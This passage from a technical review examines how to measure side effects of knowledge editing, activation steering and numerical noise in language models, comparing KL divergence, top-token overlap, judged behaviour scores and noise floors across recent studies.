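Liu and colleagues also argue that a good measure should rank methods similarly on both datasets. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of methods, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For Llama, τ was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.75 for KL, but only 0.28 for exact match with the stored answers. KL's τ was lower because of WISE, which had the lowest KL on MCF but one of the higher ones on ZsRE. KL ranks the other nine methods in the same order on both datasets, apart from ties.

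They also report a τ of −0.09 for the other conventional test, but this compares contrastive scores on MCF with teacher-forced scores on ZsRE, because ZsRE has no inserted false answers to contrast. Two different tests could give different rankings even if each was reliable. RECT, PRUNE, MEMIT and NAMET are also so close together that their order in any ranking may be mostly chance. The advantage of top-1 overlap was smaller on the other models, with a τ of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 for GPT-2 XL, but these values were still well above those for the conventional tests.

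### Drift and damage

These results show that KL and top-k overlap change consistently with the strength of an edit's protection. They don't show that the measured drift did any harm, because Liu and colleagues compared it with the size of the penalised changes inside the model, not with the number of facts the model had lost. Any distance from the reference model is zero before an edit and tends to grow as the weights move further, so drift is almost certain to match the size of these changes closely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection doesn't fully determine how well other behaviour is preserved.

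We can judge the size of the drift on unrelated prompts by comparing it with the drift on prompts an edit is meant to change. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, measured the drift on target prompts for single edits made with ROME. The average KL was 6.0 nats for GPT-2 XL, 9.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, 10.1 for Llama-3-8B and 11.6 for GPT-J. MEMIT's 0.43 nats on MCF is about 4% of the Llama value, while RLEdit's 5.62 is more than half of it. The comparison is rough because it sets a batch of 2,000 edits against single edits, but it suggests that RLEdit's effect on neighbouring facts was of a similar order of magnitude to an edit's effect on its target.

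Youssef and colleagues also used KL to check whether they could undo an edit without access to the original weights. They broke the edited weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition and removed the largest ones, where they expected to find the edit. After they removed 15 components, KL fell to 0.009 nats for GPT-2 XL and 0.60 for Llama, and the original top token returned on 94% and 80% of the prompts, respectively. For Llama, the method removed most of the edit's effect but did not fully restore the original predictions.

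The other weakness in Liu and colleagues' method is that it measures drift only on the first token of the answer. On ZsRE, this may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Each edit trains the model to give a short answer immediately, whereas an unedited chat model may begin with "The" or repeat part of the question. After 2,000 edits, the model may also answer other questions more directly, and its first token would then change even if it had lost no knowledge.

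The stored-answer scores fit this explanation. The unedited model matched ZsRE's exact answers only 0.2% of the time, compared with 5.1% after MEMIT's edits and 10.0% after AdaEdit's, which caused much more drift. The edits are unlikely to have taught the model the answers to unrelated questions, so a change of format is a more plausible cause. That would still be a side effect, but a less serious one than forgetting facts. Reading the models' full answers would show which of the two happened.

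Measuring one token can also understate drift if both models begin with the same generic word or a line break. That may be why, after MEMIT's edits, GPT-2 XL kept the same top token on 70.6% of ZsRE questions but kept an average of only 47.1% of its top five tokens.

### How many answers changed for a given KL?

Felicio's square-root relation between flips and KL came from compressed models. Liu and colleagues don't test it on edited models, but their results contain both quantities. If the relation holds, the flip rate (one minus top-1 overlap) divided by the square root of KL should stay about the same for one model on one dataset.

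On MCF, the relation seems to hold for these edits, at least at the first token of an answer. As Liu and colleagues weakened MEMIT's protection for other facts, KL rose 37-fold, but the ratio stayed between 0.35 and 0.38. For eight of the ten editing methods, the ratio was 0.35 or 0.36.

On ZsRE, the ratio was about 0.7 for six methods. It was lower, between 0.53 and 0.58, for AdaEdit, PMET and RLEdit, which had already changed more than 85% of the top tokens and so had few left to change. At a ratio of 0.7, a KL of 0.6 nats corresponds to about 54% changed tokens on ZsRE, compared with 27% on MCF. By Pinsker's inequality, this ratio implies that the flip rate was at least about as large as the average total variation. This would make sense if Llama often has several almost equally likely ways to begin an answer to a ZsRE question.

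GPT-2 XL shows the opposite pattern, with ratios of about 0.4 on MCF and 0.3 on ZsRE for most methods, so the difference isn't a fixed property of the datasets. As with compressed models, how KL converts to flips depends on the combination of model and text.

WISE is the exception on MCF, with a ratio of only 0.08, possibly because its drift is concentrated on a few prompts. WISE keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights and uses either the original weights or the edited copy for each prompt. If it used the original weights for almost every neighbouring prompt and the edited copy for a few, most predictions would stay exactly the same while a few changed completely. If all the drift came from the 2.3% of prompts whose top token changed, their average KL would be 3.9 nats, not far below the drift that ROME causes on its targets.

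The overlap scores support this explanation. WISE's overlap was 97.7% for the top token, 97.5% for the top five and 97.4% for the top ten. These scores are about equal, as they would be if a few prompts had changed completely and the rest hardly at all. WISE's ratio was also low on Qwen (0.03 on MCF and 0.09 on ZsRE) but not on GPT-2 XL. Testing the explanation would require the KL values for individual prompts, not only their averages.

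### Measuring and limiting drift in newer editors

Some 2026 work on new editing methods uses the reference model's own predictions in its tests. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine facts that are closely connected to an edit but should stay the same, such as an athlete's nationality when the edit changes the athlete's team. They count only changes from right to wrong, so questions the model already got wrong before the edit don't count as damage.

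For five existing editors on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found damage to 64.7% of these facts on average, ranging from 54.5% for GLAME to 71.2% for AlphaEdit. These rates are far higher than one would expect from the contrastive scores in other studies, probably because the facts are much closer to the edit than CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, which are about other people and places. The damage was more common where the model's internal vectors for the preserved facts were close to the vector for the edited fact. They treat this as a correlation, not proof of a cause. They also tested their own editor with KL and top-k overlap.

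FisherEdit goes a step further by using an estimate of KL to decide which weights to change. For a small change Δ to the weights, the KL divergence on a set of reference texts is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

Here Δᵢⱼ is the change to one weight, and Fᵢⱼ, its Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a change in that weight. The formula leaves out interactions between weights because calculating them would take too much computation. FisherEdit penalises each change in proportion to FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ², so it makes larger changes to weights that affect other predictions less.

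To test whether the drift estimate helped, Yang and colleagues replaced it with the same value for every weight. After 1,000 edits to Llama, edit success stayed at 99.9%, but specificity fell from 75.7% to 72.2%. The estimate therefore gave neighbouring facts modest protection without making the edits less effective.

Average drift can be low even when an edit does concentrated damage. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edited OLMo-7B to stop it from reproducing passages of its training text. Their method, OVE-MA, makes some of the passage's tokens less likely. They measured KL on random contexts and found only small changes. But on other prompts where the unedited model had correctly predicted one of the suppressed tokens, the edited model was wrong 19.3% of the time, compared with 4.1% for an earlier method,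 REVS. The suppressed tokens rarely appear in random text, so an average over such text can miss this damage.

### Drift after many edits

Editing a model repeatedly is harder than making many edits at once. MEMIT and similar methods protect other facts by using the internal vectors the model computes for those facts, but each edit to the model changes those vectors. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers commonly keep using the vectors from before the first edit to save computation, so the protection becomes less accurate as the edits accumulate. They made all their edits in one batch to avoid this problem.

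Drift accumulates faster when edits push the model's predictions in the same direction. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the total shift in the logits. If 100 equally large edits shift the logits in unrelated directions, they produce about 100 times the KL of one edit and about 10 times as many flips. If they all shift the logits in the same direction, they produce about 10,000 times the KL and 100 times as many flips. Testing a single edit can't show which case applies.

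Hakimi and colleagues measured how edits accumulate by applying 100 of them to OLMo-7B without restoring the original weights in between. They tracked perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where the unedited model scored 16.59. The table shows the average increase in perplexity over three different orders of the same edits. OVE-MA was limited to five weight updates per edit.

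| Number of edits | OVE-MA | REVS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.27 | +0.006 |
| 25 | +0.93 | +0.59 |
| 50 | +1.30 | +0.98 |
| 100 | +52.88 | +2.10 |

The increase in log perplexity is only a rough guide to KL here, because Wikipedia articles aren't random samples from the reference model. Between 25 and 100 edits, REVS's increase grew 3.4-fold, close to the fourfold growth that unrelated shifts would produce. OVE-MA's grew 19-fold between 50 and 100 edits. Even shifts in exactly the same direction would make it grow only fourfold, so the rule for small changes no longer applied by that point.

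FisherEdit was much more stable. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. The two studies used different models and different kinds of edits, so the comparison doesn't show that FisherEdit would have avoided OVE-MA's sudden deterioration.

The order of the edits can also matter as much as their number. The same 100 OVE-MA edits raised perplexity by 1.5 in one order and by 108 in another, so drift measured in one order is a poor predictor of drift in another.

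## What does drift show about steered models?

A weight edit mainly affects inputs that resemble its subject, but steering affects every prompt. For example, steering a model towards concision applies the same push to a question about French museums and a request for Python code. Researchers therefore can't set aside a group of prompts that they expect steering to leave unaffected.

In other ways, steering is easier to study than editing. Unlike repeated edits, it doesn't accumulate changes in the weights, and switching it off restores the reference model. Researchers can therefore run the same prompts at several steering strengths and plot how the model's behaviour changes.

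### Drift against steering strength

At small strengths, the shift in the logits is roughly proportional to the strength α, so total variation grows in proportion to α and KL divergence in proportion to α². Reversing the steering vector at these strengths leaves KL about the same, so KL can't be used to tell a push towards concision from an equal push away from it.

A score for a named behaviour does distinguish them, because it can go up or down:

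s(α) ≈ s(0) + bα

The slope b is positive if steering strengthens the behaviour and negative if steering weakens it. Ong and colleagues based their study on such slopes. Suppose a judge rates the initiative in a model's answers to one prompt at 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5 for steering strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04. The best-fitting line has a slope of 8.5 points per unit of strength, so it rises by 0.68 points over the full range of 0.08.

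The range matters because a unit of strength has different effects for different vectors. For each vector, Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range in which the answers stayed coherent. They counted answers as coherent if the unsteered model's perplexity on them rose by no more than 20% and they were not too repetitive. The limits ran from ±0.008 to ±0.06 on Gemma-3-4B and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

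Comparing the side effects of vectors at equal strength can give a misleading ranking. On Gemma-3-12B, Ong and colleagues report the typical side effect per unit of strength for vectors grouped by the strength at which answers begin to break down. For limits of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the medians were 5.03, 3.30 and 2.24 points, so the first group looks more than twice as disruptive as the third. But multiplying each median by the width of the group's strength range gives 0.20, 0.26 and 0.27 points, so the first group had changed slightly less by the time its answers began to break down. Comparing side effects at strengths that produce the same intended effect would be even more useful for choosing a vector.

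A slope can also miss a side effect. If steering in either direction makes answers less accurate, for example with scores of 2.0, 2.4, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.0, the slope is zero. Ong and colleagues tested whether straight lines fitted their data and found only mild curvature, with a quadratic term typically adding 0.06 to 0.075 to the share of variance explained. However, they tested only effects that already had a significant slope, which excludes symmetrical effects like this one.

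### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, from empathy and the use of analogies to caution with numbers and persistence in debugging. They built a steering vector for each one from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept the vector only if it reliably moved its target behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The behaviours whose vectors were dropped stayed on the list as possible side effects.

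They tested each vector on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets. They used different sets because some prompts give a model little chance to show a given behaviour. For example, a request to fix some code rarely calls for empathy, so one set consists of messages from upset users. For each vector, they sampled four answers to every prompt at each of five steering strengths, which came to about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4.

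Ong and colleagues averaged the slopes over the prompts to get each entry in their cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. They divided each average by its standard error to test whether it differed from zero.

With 3,432 such tests on Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary 5% threshold would produce about 170 false positives even if steering had no side effects at all. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which instead aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results it accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

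p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

where k is its position in the list and m is the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as significant. On Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 effects passed, of which one would expect at most about 56 to be false.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
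| Average number per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs with opposite effects | 39 | 95 | 53 |

The median side effect was modest, but some were large. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. Vectors also differed in how many other behaviours they changed. On the same model, the initiative vector changed 36, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed 9.

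To check that the measurements weren't producing these effects, Ong and colleagues steered along a random direction. Scores moved by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covered just six entries of the matrix and one random seed. It's also easy to pass, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little to do with anything the model computes. The result is good evidence against a fault in the scoring, but it can't show that an effect is specific to the steered behaviour. A harder test would use a vector built in the same way from prompts that differ in some irrelevant respect.

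Repeating the measurement gives better support. When they computed the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86, and the 100 largest effects had the same sign in at least 99% of cases. The averages hide differences between kinds of prompt, though. On Gemma-3-4B, after they subtracted each pair's average effect, the remaining effects on individual prompt sets correlated at only 0.28 between the halves. The matrix is therefore a better guide to a vector's overall effect than to its effect on a particular kind of prompt, such as coding requests.

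### Elaboration and terseness

Most of these side effects are correlated. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end of this pattern, and punchy phrasing and minimal answers are at the other. Many vectors, whatever their purpose, make the model either elaborate more or say less.

Ong and colleagues also estimated how many separate patterns the matrix contains, using the participation ratio:

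(Σ σₖ²)² / Σ σₖ⁴

Each σₖ is the strength of one pattern. Five equally strong patterns would give a ratio of 5, and one pattern alone would give 1. With all the behaviours on a common scale, the ratio was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 when the entries were shuffled. The count of 22 to 33 side effects per vector therefore makes steering sound more chaotic than it is. A vector that lengthens explanations will raise the scores for examples, scaffolding and initiative together, and it seems fair to count much of that as a single side effect.

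The main pattern still explained 71% to 76% of the variance after Ong and colleagues removed the relation between score and length that they had measured in unsteered answers. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise simply because the judge gives higher marks to longer answers, although vectors that moved the model further along it did change answer length more (correlation about 0.93). Overlap between the 67 definitions doesn't account for the pattern either, since the leading pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explains only 9% to 10% of the variance.

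In 43% to 50% of the significant side effects, most of the change lay outside the main pattern. On the Gemma models, this was usually true of effects on safety-related behaviours, so a developer would learn little about them from a quick check of whether answers have become longer or shorter.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Being able to predict side effects by comparing steering vectors would save a lot of work. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the vectors for thoroughness and caution have a high cosine similarity, one might expect steering towards either to increase both.

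On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where two behaviours each significantly affected the other, the effects had opposite signs like this in 18% to 26% of pairs. Most of these opposite effects held up when Ong and colleagues retested both effects in each pair together: all 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 they could test on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

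Any symmetric measure, including cosine and its symmetric refinements, must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects in such a pair. The similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, so it leads to the same prediction for both effects.

The argument is correct but explains less of cosine similarity's failure to predict side effects than Ong and colleagues suggest. If a quarter of the mutual pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still get the sign right in seven cases out of eight. Cosine similarity did far worse than that. It explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best variant reached 23%. Most of the failure must have another cause, presumably that the model's later layers transform the vector before it affects the output.

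Ong and colleagues also examined a common safety check, which compares a new vector with the direction associated with refusal. They found that low similarity was no evidence that the vector would leave refusal unchanged.

### Forecasting side effects

Their own method treats the behaviour someone steers and the behaviour that might change differently. It needs only ordinary answers from the unsteered model, between 1,288 and 2,039 of them, with the judge's scores. From these, Ong and colleagues fit a linear probe for each behaviour, which estimates its score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at that layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast is

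effect of steering i on behaviour j ∝ rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ is the probe. The effect of steering towards A on B can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect of steering towards B on A. For example, suppose W is left out, the steering vectors are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and the probes are r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (0.5, 0.5). Each vector raises its own behaviour. Steering towards A also raises B by 0.5, but steering towards B changes A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0.6 in both directions.

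The table compares the forecasts with raw cosine similarity. The first two rows give the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for a newly steered behaviour, using only targets that the probes could recognise well. The last two rows give the share of effects whose sign each method predicted correctly, among the tenth it predicted to be largest.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
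|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Correct sign, cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct sign, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |

The forecasts ranked side effects better than cosine did, but their correlations were still far below the maximum of 0.83 to 0.91 that the reliability of the measurements would allow. On the full list of 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

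When assessing how well the forecast predicts the signs of effects, Ong and colleagues emphasise the comparison with always guessing the more common sign, which was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast's advantage over cosine was only 1 to 4 points in a matched comparison, within the margin of error on each model. But, unlike cosine, the forecast can cover behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector. When it correctly flagged one of the largest effects, it also got the sign right 90% to 97% of the time. However, the tenth of effects it flagged included only about a fifth of the largest ones.

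The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was measured than on which was steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour 5% to 15%. Some behaviours are easy to disturb, and a list of them would have predicted the largest effects better than the forecast did. If someone checked the five behaviours that changed most on average under other vectors, 42% to 54% of them would be among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of five chosen by the forecast. Making such a list requires steering the model in many ways first, so the forecast is most useful for a model that nobody has tested.

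### Three kinds of specificity

Ong and colleagues treat all 66 other behaviours alike. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) sort side effects by how close they are to the purpose of the steering. In one of their two cases, they steer a model to rely on the text in its prompt when that text contradicts what the model learned in training.

| Specificity | What should stay the same | Test in this case |
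|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K |
| Control | Closely related behaviour | Answering from memory when the prompt contains no text |
| Robustness | The same related behaviour under unusual conditions | Answering correctly when the prompt contains a distracting text |

Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and compared each test score with the unsteered model's. In one case, they steered models to rely more on the supplied text. The models followed it more faithfully, kept their general abilities and could still answer from memory, but they became more likely to be misled by irrelevant text. This makes sense, because the vector increases reliance on the prompt whether or not the text is relevant. In the other case, steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests mostly preserved general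 abilities but weakened the models' safeguards under adversarial conditions.

The distinction between control and robustness is useful because both concern the same behaviour, so a developer could check for the right side effect and still miss it by using only ordinary prompts. The harder prompts in CounterFact+ exposed a similar problem in edited models.

The evidence that steering preserves general abilities is weaker than the evidence that it harms robustness. In the refusal case, one method lowered Llama-8B's MMLU accuracy from 55% to 48%, which Goyal and Daumé count as no significant change. With 500 questions per test, a loss of several points can easily fail to reach significance. The one clear failure was a directly trained steering vector, which lowered Qwen-7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. It also improved the intended behaviour least, raising compliance with harmless requests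 from 84% to 88%, while the other four methods reached 91% to 94%.

Goyal and Daumé chose one steering strength per method to balance the intended effect against the related behaviour, and they report results only at that strength. Their results describe carefully tuned steering and don't show how quickly the side effects would grow at higher strengths.

### More change without improvement

A steered model can appear to improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), a workshop study, compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the overall metrics did not show the difference.

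Suppose an unsteered model gives a probability of 0.4 to a stereotyped answer, 0.4 to an unstereotyped one and 0.2 to an unrelated one. Steering might change these to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) or to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Both changes raise the probability of the unstereotyped answer to 0.5, but the second leaves the stereotyped answer as likely as before. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases, so a drift score wouldn't distinguish them either, and one has to look at which answers lost probability.

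The study's hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes a model's activations point in more similar directions, so one vector affects many behaviours at once. If that's right, tests on a pretrained model may be weak evidence about the chat model that people use.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, steered a model towards correct reasoning. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle where the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including where it drops a line of calculation and backtracks. It reached the target on about 71% of problems.

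A linear probe could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be correct. By the end of a solution, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues tested whether adding more of a correctness direction to the activations would make the model right more often. They tried directions from three methods, at different places in the model and at different points in the solution, and compared each steered answer with an unsteered one for the same problem.

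In one test on 256 problems, steering corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, a flip rate of 3.5% and an accuracy gain of 0.4 percentage points. Another method corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and a third corrected 3 and spoiled 7. The last result is weak evidence of harm, because if each change were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, ten changes would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

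When Nwadike and colleagues steered before every calculation instead of only the first, or at further points as well, more answers changed, but the increase was mainly in answers that got worse. Stronger steering also tended to change more outcomes, both for better and for worse, although they tested this on only 16 problems per setting. A plot of changed answers against steering strength would have risen in these experiments, and someone might have taken the rise as a sign that the steering was working.

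The model is tiny and handles only one puzzle, so larger models may respond differently. Its size allowed a more thorough search for a useful direction than would be practical in a large model. One of the three methods optimised the vector to make correct answers more probable, but it still didn't reliably help when the model generated its own solutions.

### Judged behaviour and changed predictions

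Unlike KL divergence or total variation, scores for named behaviours show what changed. A developer can act on learning that answers became less thorough, but not on a drift of 0.05 nats. However, someone must list the behaviours in advance. Ong and colleagues' list is long, but a steered model could begin to mix up dates or switch languages without any of the 67 scores clearly showing it. Scoring 128,000 answers on 67 behaviours also takes more than 8 million judgments per model.

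The names given to behaviours also depend on the language model that judges the answers. A second model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first's, but two language models may make the same mistakes. One of the study's authors rated answers for 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. The correlation between the author's ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the target of 0.70. These figures are rough because there were only 20 answers per behaviour, but we should be cautious about assuming that a label like "initiative" describes a behaviour accurately.

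Distributional drift needs no list and no judge. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a related measure alongside judged scores. They gave two models system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Besides having a judge score the intended trait and the coherence of the text, they calculated how predictable the steered text was to the unsteered model:

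H = −(1/T) Σ_t ln p(y_t | y_<t)

This is the cross-entropy of a steered answer y with T tokens. Herbster and colleagues computed p with a system prompt that asked for the good behaviour, so the measure is the distance from how the model ought to behave, and it can fall as steering takes effect. For compassion, it was lowest at the strengths they had selected using the judge, which is a quite different measure.

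Cross-entropy isn't a pure measure of drift, however. If the steered model q draws its tokens at random, the expected cross-entropy at each position is

KL(q‖p) + entropy of q

The second term is the steered model's own uncertainty. If an unsteered model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, text sampled from it has a cross-entropy of 1.03 nats. If steering makes the model choose the first token every time, the cross-entropy falls to 0.69, even though the model has drifted a long way. Repetitive text can also lower the cross-entropy because it is easy to predict. This matters in practice because Herbster and colleagues found that uniform steering, which adds the same vector at every token, produced the most repetition in long conversations. Computing KL on a fixed text avoids the problem.

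They also tested two selective methods, which steer a token only if its activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary between, for example, honest and dishonest text. This gives steering some of the locality of an edit. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, even at strengths chosen to keep the text coherent, and selective steering generally lowered them less. One selective method still did badly with honesty on Llama-3.3-70B because ordinary text fell near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method steered many tokens that had nothing to do with honesty.

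A steered model's behaviour can change even when a limit is set on how much less predictable its text may become. Ong and colleagues limited the rise in perplexity to 20%, equivalent to 0.18 nats per token, to exclude broken text. The jump of more than a point in initiative occurred at steering strengths within that limit.

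## When is measured drift larger than noise?

A model can seem to drift even when nobody has altered it, because the answers and the probabilities behind them often differ between two runs of the same weights on the same prompts. The difference between two such runs is the noise floor. Drift in an altered model is evidence of a side effect only if it clearly exceeds this floor.

### Sampling and rounding

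The most obvious source of noise is sampling. When Nicholson repeated prompts at a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different. At a temperature of 0, the software should always pick the most probable token, but 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 9% of Llama-3.1-8B's were still distinct. In 30 runs of a prompt, that is about seven different answers from GPT-4o-mini and three from Llama.

Comparing next-token distributions instead of sampled text removes sampling noise but not the variation that occurs even at temperature 0, which comes mainly from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, fast GPU programs choose the order according to the shape of the data. A prompt's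 logits can therefore depend on which other prompts the GPU processes in the same batch.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran ten exam questions 50 times on each of four models, in batches with other questions. Among the ten most probable tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Most varied so little partly because they were near zero. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but a small shift in a logit hardly changes a probability close to 0 or 1, so the noise in probabilities is largest where several tokens have substantial probabilities.

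### How high is the noise floor?

Lu and Ni (2026) measured the noise floor in KL divergence in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* They ran Qwen3-8B on 256 fixed texts of 768 tokens and changed only the order of the additions, for example by using different kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation) or by splitting the model over several GPUs. Every such comparison gave a KL of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text, or 0.0002 to 0.0003 nats per token if this total covers all 768 tokens. Reruns with the same kernels gave exactly the same numbers.

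This floor is negligible for some interventions but not for others. When Lu and Ni compressed Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights produced about 0.047 nats of drift per token, and 8-bit weights produced 0.0005, only about twice the floor measured on Qwen. They used 32-bit arithmetic for the Mistral measurements, which avoids most of the noise.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Lu and Ni found almost none between 8 and 256 texts at a time. Lu and Ni kept the choice of kernels fixed, which may explain the difference. "Batch-invariant" kernels always add numbers in the same order, but they ran at 55% of the normal speed when serving 32 requests at once and at 81% when scoring fixed text.

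The number format and the way the model processes a text can matter more than the batch. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, compared generating a text token by token with processing the whole text in one pass. The KL between the two was 0.0011 nats per token in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits, and 0.000018 in FP16, which keeps more. In 32-bit arithmetic it was below a billionth. The BF16 value is close to the 0.0014 nats that llama.cpp's documentation gives for an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B. Anyone who saves the reference model's probabilities during generation and then scores the altered model in one pass could mistake this gap for drift. Scoring the text in one pass with each model avoids this.

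Small differences in probability can change many complete answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a case in which the same model's outputs diverged between GPU types on 88.9% of GSM8K problems. Stricter control of the arithmetic reduced the share to 0.15% or less.

Mixture-of-experts models may be even noisier. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and rounding can change which ones are chosen. Lu and Ni found that 16-bit and 32-bit runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed on 12% of these choices.

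Commercial services add variation that outsiders can't control, since successive requests may go to different machines. For example, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. The paper treats each value as a random sample and tests whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, which makes more sense than comparing two single readings.

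### Exact ties

Low-precision logits can also make two tokens tie. In BF16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if token A has a logit of 20.05 and token B has 20.03, both round to 20. The software then has to break the tie, perhaps by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If that token is B, a rise of only 0.02 in A's logit makes it round to 20.125 and changes the choice to A, even though A's unrounded logit was already higher than B's.

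Felicio found exact ties for the top token at between 0.15% and 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16%. These ties accounted for most of the flips under the smallest perturbations. If a tiny disturbance reversed half the ties in the median case, the flip rate would be about 0.6%, half the 1.2% that llama.cpp reports for 8-bit Llama 2 7B. Felicio addressed the ties by computing the final layer, which produces the logits, in 32-bit arithmetic.

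### Errors in calculating KL

Software can miscalculate KL even when the logits are correct. Yang and colleagues tested PyTorch's standard KL function on two 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In FP16, the function understated the mean KL by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other. It also returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens, although KL can't be negative.

Rounding error can exceed a small KL divergence because the positive and negative terms of the KL nearly cancel. Suppose the reference model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and an intervention raises B's logit by 0.01. In millionths of a nat, the three terms are 1,505.26, −2,096.85 and 602.10, which add up to only 10.51. Rounding to FP16 can change a probability near 0.3 by up to 0.04%. An error that large in the altered model's probability for B changes the second term by about 120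 millionths, which is more than ten times the true total and can easily make the computed KL negative.

PyTorch users have reported negative KL values since 2019, and the usual advice is to replace them with zero. This leaves the many wrong positive values uncorrected and can bias the average upwards, because it removes errors in only one direction. Using more precision inside the KL function doesn't solve the problem if its input probabilities are already rounded. When Yang and colleagues corrected the function but gave it the same FP16 probabilities, it overstated the first copy's mean KL by 16.5%.

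Their remedy is to work from the logits and to add only terms that can't be negative:

KL = Σ_v q(v) (w e^w − e^w + 1), where w = ln(p(v) / q(v))

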